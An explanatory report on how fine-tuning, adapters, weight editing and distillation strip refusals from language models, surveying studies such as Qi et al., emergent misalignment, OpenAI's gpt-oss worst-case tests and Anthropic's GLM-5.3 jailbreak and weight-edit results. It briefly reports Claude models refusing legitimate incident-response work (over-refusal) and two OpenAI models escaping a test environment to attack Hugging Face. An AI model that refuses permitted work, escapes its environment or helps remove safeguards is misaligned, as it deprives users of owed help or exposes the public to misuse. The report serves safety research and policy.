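# Removing AI Models' Safeguards Through Fine-Tuning and Distillation, and What Counts as Circumvention

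## Safeguards, training platforms and the parties involved

Safeguards are the limits that AI companies put on what their models will do. A chatbot may decline a request for help with a weapon, a filter may stop the request before it reaches the chatbot, and the company may refuse to serve certain customers. Many of these companies let customers train a model further on data they choose, as do cloud services that offer other companies' models. That training can weaken or remove safeguards, sometimes because the customer wants it to and sometimes as a side effect of teaching the model something harmless. A customer can also avoid safeguards less directly by training a second model on the first one's answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities without its limits.

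Engineers and lawyers mean different things when they ask whether someone who removes a model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation has "circumvented" them. In both senses, the answer depends on where the safeguards were and who controlled them.

### Weights and refusals

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Such a model computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word across a very large body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error until the predictions are good.

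At that point the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, for instance by showing it many such requests paired with refusals. This training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The file contains no separate list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. Refusal removal is any change to the weights that makes a model stop declining requests. Practitioners call it abliteration when someone edits the weights directly. The work used to take time and deep expertise, but in 2026 it became much more accessible and popular, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

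Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Safety training also produces over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes a case from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused a large part of the work because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one.

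### Three places to put a safeguard

Trained refusals are only one kind of safeguard. Developers of the most capable closed models usually combine training, content classifiers and the enforcement of use policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Training changes the model's weights, classifiers run in the software around the model, and use policies are part of the legal terms.

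The software layer consists of ordinary programs that run alongside the model. A classifier, often a smaller AI model, checks each prompt and answer and blocks any it labels harmful. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, a separate service screens prompts and outputs in real time for certain categories of harm when filtering is switched on. The provider can also keep logs, check who its customers are, and close accounts.

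The legal layer is a licence or service agreement, usually with an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. The licensor is the company that releases the model and sets these terms. The terms can't prevent a breach, but they give the licensor grounds to act if it discovers one.

How many of these safeguards a customer can avoid depends mainly on whether the customer can get the model's weights. Customers can use a closed model only through its provider's service, by sending text to the provider's computers and receiving text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, under whatever licence applies, and run them on any machine large enough. The licence may be restrictive, and the maker may not have published the training data. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global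 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

| Safeguard | Closed model, on the provider's servers | Open-weight model, after download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present; only the provider can alter the weights, including at a customer's request | Present at first; whoever has the file can train or edit them away |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The provider runs them | Absent unless the new operator adds them, and the operator can switch them off |
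| Logs, identity checks, account closure | The provider controls them | The maker has none; a hosting company may have its own |
| Correction or recall | The provider can replace the model for everyone | Old copies keep working |
| Licence and acceptable use policy | Apply, and the provider can see many breaches | May still apply, but the maker rarely sees a breach |

The row on recall shows an important difference, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could also stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, but it could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

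The maker of an open-weight model can publish filters alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is valuable, though a user who has the model can trivially disable the filters. In practice, whoever runs the model next becomes responsible for filtering. NVIDIA, which hosts the open-weight model Inkling, tells developers to add their own content filtering, monitoring and rate limits.

Trained refusals are the only technical safeguard that reliably comes with a downloaded model, but further training can undo them. Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that made Inkling, wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals in an open-weight release are not a durable safeguard, meaning one that survives further training. The company therefore trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and measured what those versions could do, assuming that someone else would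 soon make the same change.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might fine-tune a general model to write in its house style or to sort insurance claims. In the simplest form, each training example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants. Customers can also supply pairs of answers with the better one marked, or a scoring rule that the model learns to satisfy by trial and error. Google Cloud offers all three methods for its closed Gemini models and gives typical sizes from a few dozen prompts to a few thousand examples, a tiny fraction of the text used to train the original model.

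Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The cheaper and now very common alternative leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones, an adapter. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA leaves a table W as it is and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds, so that the model computes with

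W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With B 4,000 by 10 and A 10 by 4,000, the adapter holds 80,000, or half of one percent. The finished file may come to only tens of megabytes, and an operator can swap one adapter for another without reloading the base model, as University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains.

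When a customer trains an adapter that suppresses refusals, the original weights stay intact, and detaching the adapter brings the refusals back. While the adapter is attached, though, the combined model behaves as if the safeguard were gone. An engineer interested in behaviour will call this "removal", but a lawyer may find it harder to decide whether it falls under a clause about "modifying" the weights.

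Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike the methods above, it requires access only to the teacher's answers, not its weights, so keeping a model closed does not rule it out. It is also an ordinary industry practice. In the last phase of Inkling's training, its makers used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

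### Two kinds of training platform

A training platform is a service on which customers fine-tune models they did not build. These services exist largely because the models are so big. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists the full version of the Inkling model at about two terabytes, which is far too large for any ordinary computer.

On one kind of platform, a provider fine-tunes its own closed model for the customer and keeps the result. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes how Google does this with adapters. Google's machines load the frozen base model and the customer's examples, train an adapter, and put it in storage reserved for that customer. The customer then receives an address to send prompts to. When a prompt arrives, the system fetches the adapter and passes both to the shared base model, which uses the adapter for that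 one request and is otherwise unchanged.

AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a similar offer from Amazon, which trains a private copy of an older Anthropic model for the customer. "Private" in these offers means that other customers can't use the model. It still runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can put filters around it and can also retire it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning business. It barred new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base model.

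Keeping a model's weights private only partly protects its safeguards if customers can fine-tune it, because they still decide what the provider trains into it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued for this reason that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open model, since a handful of examples had been enough to override refusals in both kinds.

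The other kind of platform trains open-weight models from many makers and lets customers download the weights. It mostly supplies computing power and the software to manage it. Large cloud companies offer both kinds. For example, *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026) tells Google customers that they can use managed tuning for Gemini or tune open models such as Meta's Llama and handle the weights themselves.

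The distinction between the two is blurry at the company level. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models alongside Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Microsoft has continued to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o for existing customers, so the platform and the maker can be different firms even when the model is closed. It is more useful to ask whether the customer can take each finished model's weights off the platform.

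Thinking Machines sees hosted fine-tuning as a stage between chat access and open weights, because the provider can monitor use, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. That seems right when the provider withholds the model's weights. Once a customer has exported the weights, the provider can't do any of these things outside its own platform.

### Who is involved: the case of Tinker

Tinker, Thinking Machines' training platform, belongs to the second kind. It began as a private test in October 2025, with early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety group Redwood Research working on problems such as theorem proving and chemistry, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it opened to everyone on December 12, 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, customers bring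 the data and write the training procedure, while the company runs the computation on its machines. The service trains LoRA adapters, which customers can download and run elsewhere.

Suppose a security firm wants a model that helps its analysts take apart malicious software, and finds that existing models over-refuse. It picks Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that Tinker offers, buys a collection of worked examples from a data vendor, trains an adapter, and moves the finished model to a cloud company that will run it. Six parties now have some part in the model:

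- The **customer** is the security firm. It chooses the data and the purpose.
- The **platform** is Thinking Machines, which does the training.
- The **maker of the base model** is Moonshot AI. It did the original safety training and set the licence, and it may never learn that the firm exists.
- The **owner of the dataset** is the vendor, whose own licence may restrict what buyers train on it.
- The **host of the finished model** is the cloud company. After export, it is the outside party best placed to run filters or notice misuse.
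- The **end users** are the analysts, who may have agreed to nothing except their employer's rules.

Most of the agreements among these parties are between two of them. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), a customer's right to use Kimi K2 comes from Moonshot's terms, to which Thinking Machines is not a party. The customer is responsible for the data it uploads. Thinking Machines may monitor what customers do but is not obliged to. A host adds its own terms. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Inkling on trial, lists its own service terms and model agreement alongside the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence, and also refers users to Thinking Machines' acceptable use policy.

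One company can also fill several of these roles. Thinking Machines is the platform for Kimi K2, and both platform and maker for Inkling. It can host finished models as well, since its announcement of *Tinker*'s general release described a way to connect a trained model directly to other software. As a maker, it has a separate policy for its own weights, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers modified versions and makes customers responsible for the people they serve. Its terms for a free research service forbid customers to fine-tune or download the company's proprietary models, so a customer can breach those terms by doing what another contract with the company is meant to allow.

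Suppose the security firm's model no longer declines anything. What was technically removed and whether removing it broke a rule are separate questions. The training may have suppressed the refusals that Moonshot put into the weights, or the firm may simply have moved the model to a host that runs no filters, in which case those refusals could be as strong as before. Any rule against removing the safeguard might be in Moonshot's licence, the platform's terms, the vendor's contract or a statute. US copyright law, for example, restricts the circumvention of a "technological measure", meaning a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work or protects the copyright owner's rights in it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and leaves out an optional filter has lost a safeguard but may not have broken any rule. Distilling a closed model against its provider's terms does break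 a rule, even though it leaves that model's safeguards unchanged.

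## How further training weakens a model's safeguards

A fine-tuning run has one goal, which is to make the customer's example answers more probable. Suppose the examples are prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with desired answers y₁, y₂ and so on. Starting from the existing weights θ, the training program looks for a change Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

−log p(y₁ | x₁; θ + Δ) − log p(y₂ | x₂; θ + Δ) − …

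Here p is the probability that the model gives the desired answer to the prompt, and each term shrinks as p rises. Unless the platform adds its own refusal examples, no term depends on whether the model still refuses to help with a weapon, so those refusals survive only if training on the customer's examples happens not to change them.

### The 2023 experiments

In 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how fine-tuning affected both models' refusals. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of replies that received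 a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 chat model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service. None of them appeared among the 330 test requests, so the model had learned to comply with almost any request rather than memorising some forbidden answers. A hundred examples raised Llama 2's rate to 80.0%, although developers had used thousands or even millions to train it to refuse. Ten examples with no openly harmful content could also raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3%.

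Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the sort of data an honest customer might use. Training on them weakened the model's safeguards much less than training on the harmful examples did, but a customer would have had no reason to expect any weakening. (The starting rates vary because the researchers gave the model each dataset's usual standing instructions, both before and after training.) Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others, so a customer who spot-checked a different topic might have noticed little.

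Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the accidental damage to safeguards. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. The other is that training a model to be more helpful conflicts with training it to decline requests. Either could be right, but neither explains why ten examples would be enough to cause the damage. Much of the later research has been about that question. Both models they tested are now long obsolete.

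### Why so little training is enough

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

p(reply) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply, although it could in principle make harmful text less likely at every position, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). A safety-trained model is much more likely to open with an apology, and even a model without safety training will usually refuse after that opening. But if the reply opens as an answer, the probabilities of later tokens are close to what they were before safety training, and the model tends to finish the answer. Researchers call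 this pattern "shallow" alignment.

If this is right, a training run can weaken the safeguards by changing how replies begin, without undoing the safety training as a whole. A handful of examples that go straight to the answer all train the model to change those first few tokens. The researchers found that harmful fine-tuning shifted the early tokens more than the later ones, which fits this account. It would also help explain the Alpaca and Dolly results, since harmless answers don't open with apologies either.

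The experiments used Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and the researchers noted that safety might have other kinds of "depth" besides position in the reply. Safety training also need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared an ordinary safety training method with a staged one, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at successive positions in a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one. Models trained with the staged method were also harder to mislead by writing the start of their reply for them. That is an easier test than keeping safeguards intact through further training, which can change the later tokens too.

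A second explanation concerns the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A "direction" is a particular pattern across that list, and a weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the pattern is present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that in each chat model studied, one direction largely controlled whether the model refused. Models that had declined nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply when the pattern was suppressed, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

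The second result, that adding the pattern produces refusals, makes it unlikely that the pattern merely accompanies them. Because activations come from the weights, editing the weights can suppress the pattern permanently, which is how abliteration works.

Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal in the same model, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were different for each kind, and some components of refusal remained after the researchers suppressed a direction. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The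 single-direction account therefore seems too simple as a description of how refusal works inside the model, but it predicts fairly well what happens when someone strengthens or weakens one of the directions.

Models also seem to recognise harm separately from refusing it. *Minionese* describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found one internal direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, and showed that a model can still recognise a request as harmful while complying with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the internal signal of harm at certain positions in the text grows clearer as a harmful reply continues. This suggests that removing refusals often breaks the connection between recognising a harmful request and declining it, without erasing what the model knows about harm or other subjects. That would also explain why models can lose their refusals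 and remain good at chemistry.

The two explanations are compatible. The internal pattern could be what makes an apology the most likely opening, in which case weakening the pattern would also change the first few words. But nobody has shown that this accounts for every case of accidental damage, and some training changes much more than refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect now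 known as emergent misalignment.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. The first model seems to have learned something more general from its data, roughly how a character who secretly harms users would behave. In a follow-up the same year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal patterns that fit this idea, including one most active on text from morally dubious characters. They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

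The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. A second model, which the researchers had trained to comply with such requests, refused far fewer but gave fewer alarming answers to the open-ended questions. A customer who checked only whether a fine-tuned model still declined to help with weapons could have judged the first model safe. The 20% figure depends on the questions, which the researchers chose partly because they brought out the behaviour, and most of the first model's answers remained normal.

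### Refusals, useful answers and capability

Reports that a model has "lost its safeguards" often run together three quantities:

- The **refusal rate** is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. It depends heavily on which requests the testers choose and how they phrase them.
- The **usefulness** of the harmful answers is how far the answers the model does give would help someone carry out the harm.
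- The **underlying capability** is how well the model can do the dangerous task when it is trying and has suitable tools, whether or not it would normally agree to.

A model that rarely refuses can still give useless answers. The harmfulness rate in the 2023 experiments measures something between the first two quantities, because a grader who reads a reply can see that it complies and goes into detail but usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. When Qi and colleagues trained for longer on harmless data, the harmfulness rate didn't necessarily keep rising. They thought this was probably because excessive training had made the model worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

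In a hypothetical example, someone removes an open-weight model's refusals. Testers then give the model 200 requests for help with a difficult and dangerous technical task and try out its answers in a safe setting. They also give it harmless problems that take the same skills.

| Invented numbers | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 190 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Replies that appear to comply fully | 8 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
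| Replies that would actually work | 1 of 200 | 26 of 200 |
| Score on harmless problems needing the same skills | 12% | 13% |

The refusal rate has fallen from 95% to zero, and the number of replies that appear to comply has risen twentyfold. But the model can still solve only about one problem in eight, so most of the 160 impressive-looking replies are wrong. The change matters to someone who has only this model, because they now get 26 working answers instead of one. It matters very little to someone who could already download another model that scores 13% and doesn't refuse.

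If the model had scored 60% on the harmless problems, the same edit would have produced about 120 working answers. The refusal rate would have fallen by the same amount in both cases, so a tester who wants to know what a modified model can do has to measure capability directly.

Some official testers now report capability and safeguards separately. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall capability and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. It rated the safeguards as mixed and noted that they allowed the model to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

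### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that companies shouldn't estimate the danger of an open-weight model by testing how often the released version refuses, as they often have, because a determined attacker will change it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to build a model of this class from scratch.

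The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal. They compared it with three other open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its risk framework. For biology, "High" means that a model can give novices real help in making known biological threats.

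The biology results show that much of an apparent gain can come from removing refusals. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals weren't the obstacle, the modified model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even after training aimed at that skill. The researchers attributed most of the overall improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browser.

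The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On those, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and some three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The original model never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so training away its refusals could not improve its results. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither it nor any other model they tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

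OpenAI, which was assessing its own product, concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models but would not advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model. The other open-weight models in the comparison received no equivalent training and would probably have scored higher with it, which would have made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. But the researchers acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

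The conclusion applies to gpt-oss compared with other models in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that judging each release only by the risk it adds could mislead, because a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous level. They wrote that if models kept improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight ones might reach the "High" level.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

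By September 2026, an open-weight model could do the kind of cyber work that gpt-oss had failed at. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic had limited access to its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because of the same ability.

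*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests of cyber capability. In the first, models had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the second, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, which fits CAISI's judgment that those two were about equal in cyber capability.

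GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic's researchers tested three general ways around this in a simulated environment, running each variant 50 times. The model complied 64% of the time when they gave it a false pretext, 92% when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning, and 100% after they edited its weights. The 92% figure is roughly what the shallow account would predict, since the model mostly continued reasoning that someone else had started.

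Editing the weights took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the original model refused more than 90% and the edited one refused between 2% and 12%. The same edited model complied every time in the simulation, which shows how much a refusal rate depends on the test. Its scores on science questions did not drop, which is good evidence that the edit left general ability intact, though those questions don't test whether the model builds exploits as well as before.

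Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But as Vonk explains, Anthropic's service doesn't let customers write the beginning of Claude's reasoning, and customers can't edit Claude's weights because they don't have them. Only the false pretext tested how well Claude's refusals hold up under the same pressure. The other two results reflect Anthropic's control over access, and they don't show that refusals trained into Claude would survive if someone obtained its weights.

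Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic described the model as lacking "meaningful safeguards", but Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after launch to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Vonk points out that both may be true, because whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks could be removed. Modified versions were online within days of the weights' release.

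CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Vonk also summarises, supports the finding about capability but makes the gap with American models look larger. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind the best US models. On the same browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits. Both organisations switched off the US models' safeguards for these comparisons, as a test of capability requires.

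Removing refusals worked almost completely on both gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, and neither model lost much general ability. In the cyber tests, removal didn't make gpt-oss more useful to an attacker, because the model hadn't been refusing beforehand and couldn't finish the attacks. With GLM-5.3, removal gives an attacker a model that can sometimes build a working exploit from start to finish. The attacker would have to rent data-centre hardware to run it, because the model is too large for a laptop.

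## What distillation copies and what it leaves behind

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The teacher itself stays unchanged, unlike a model whose refusals are fine-tuned away. The distiller sends the teacher a large number of prompts, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The student is usually an existing model that already writes fluently, so the teacher's answers mainly have to add skill.

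### Learning from probabilities or from text

At each position in a reply, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Call the teacher's probabilities q and the student's p. A distiller who can see q usually trains the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trace this classical version to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. For a prompt x and a reply y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

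L = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × log [ q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

The inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and the outer sum covers every position t in the reply. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. (Distillers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, using a setting called temperature, so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more.)

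A distiller who sees only text has to treat each token the teacher wrote as the one right answer:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers as the targets. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it because the probabilities of its teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, were not available.

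Suppose that for the next word in a reply, the teacher gives 60% to "usually", 30% to "often" and 10% to everything else. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities gets all those numbers from a single reply, while a student trained on its text gets only one word and has to learn the proportions from many similar sentences. With enough replies sampled from the teacher, though, both methods train the student toward the same probabilities, so a distiller without access to them can make up for it by collecting more replies.

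In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student writes the replies and the training program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each token. This method suits a company distilling its own model, or anyone with an open-weight teacher, better than someone with only chat access to a closed model.

### Why abilities can arrive without refusals

As in any fine-tuning, a student trained only on a teacher's answers to programming prompts gets no training in when to refuse. To copy the teacher's refusals, a distiller would have to send requests the teacher refuses, and a distiller who wants coding ability has little reason to do that. The student still becomes a better programmer in general, including on tasks the teacher would have declined, because finding a flaw in a harmless program takes much the same skill as finding one in a bank's software.

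Filters don't transfer, because they are not part of the teacher model. If a filter replaces a blocked answer with a standard notice and the distiller keeps that notice in the training data, the student may learn to write similar notices, but those would be trained refusals rather than a filter. The provider's logs and identity checks don't transfer either.

A student model's refusals depend on how it refused before distillation, how much of that behavior the new training damaged, what refusals the data contained, and whether the developer added safety training afterwards. Studies of distilled models often can't separate the effects of these factors.

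### Evidence that students are less safe

The most studied student models are those that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in early 2025. DeepSeek trained existing models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on about 800,000 samples from its own reasoning model, R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 had received safety training, but DeepSeek documented none for the students.

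*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with its teacher and with the Llama model it started as. The figures are the percentage of responses (conversations, in the phishing test) that an automatic grader judged safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, before distillation | The student | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break company policies or regulations | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
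| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code-running tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama, its starting model, on every test, and much less safe on one. But the teacher was not very safe either, and the student was safer than the teacher on the cyberattack test. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training, as Qi and colleagues had seen with ordinary datasets. When the student and Llama both gave unsafe answers to the same request, the student's tended to be more helpful, presumably because distillation had made it more capable. The student also fully or partly refused slightly more harmless requests than Llama did (5.2% against 3.2%), so it had not simply become more compliant.

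*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a smaller loss in a Chinese-language evaluation. Six R1 students were 2.17% less accurate than their starting models at identifying risky content. The test measures whether a model recognises harm, and a model can keep that ability even after it stops refusing harmful requests. After the researchers gave them extra safety training, the students scored better than the original models and reasoned about as well as before, so a developer can evidently make a student safer without losing what distillation added.

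Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that students simply learn whatever refusals the data contain. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, and trained three small open-weight models on its safe replies. All three then gave unsafe answers more often on a separate test. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma 2, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3, though the change for Llama could be due to chance. o1-mini's own rate was 3.1%.

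About a third of o1-mini's replies were what the researchers call boundary answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A small student may learn from these to engage with the subject without learning the care. When the researchers removed these answers from the training data, the safety loss shrank and in some cases reversed. All three students also became worse at school mathematics, so the training seems to have harmed them generally, which may explain part of the safety loss. A student seems to need refusals in the data to learn to refuse from its teacher, but including them is clearly not enough.

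Training the student on the teacher's probabilities may not help preserve safety. Zhang and colleagues cite concurrent work in which distilling from probabilities weakened safety more than distilling from text.

### Evidence that refusals and other traits carry over

Some developers distil refusals on purpose. *Aya Model* (2024) describes this for Aya, an open multilingual model. Its developers gave a teacher model safety instructions, collected its refusals of known harmful prompts in many languages, and trained Aya on those refusals without the instructions. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a localised form of on-policy distillation to distil a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student took on the teacher's safety but didn't over-refuse.

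Over-refusal can also carry over, at least in principle. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports that, with one prompt format, its Gemma 3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student 10%. The study changed the format because a student that faithfully copied this teacher would have become more likely to refuse such requests.

Students can also pick up refusal habits that nobody meant to teach. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) counted the opening phrases of models' replies to a set of test prompts. Vicuna, an early open chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, began with "I'm sorry" 50% or 59% of the time, depending on its size, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence by itself, since the figure for GPT-4 was 51% and an apology is an obvious way to decline.

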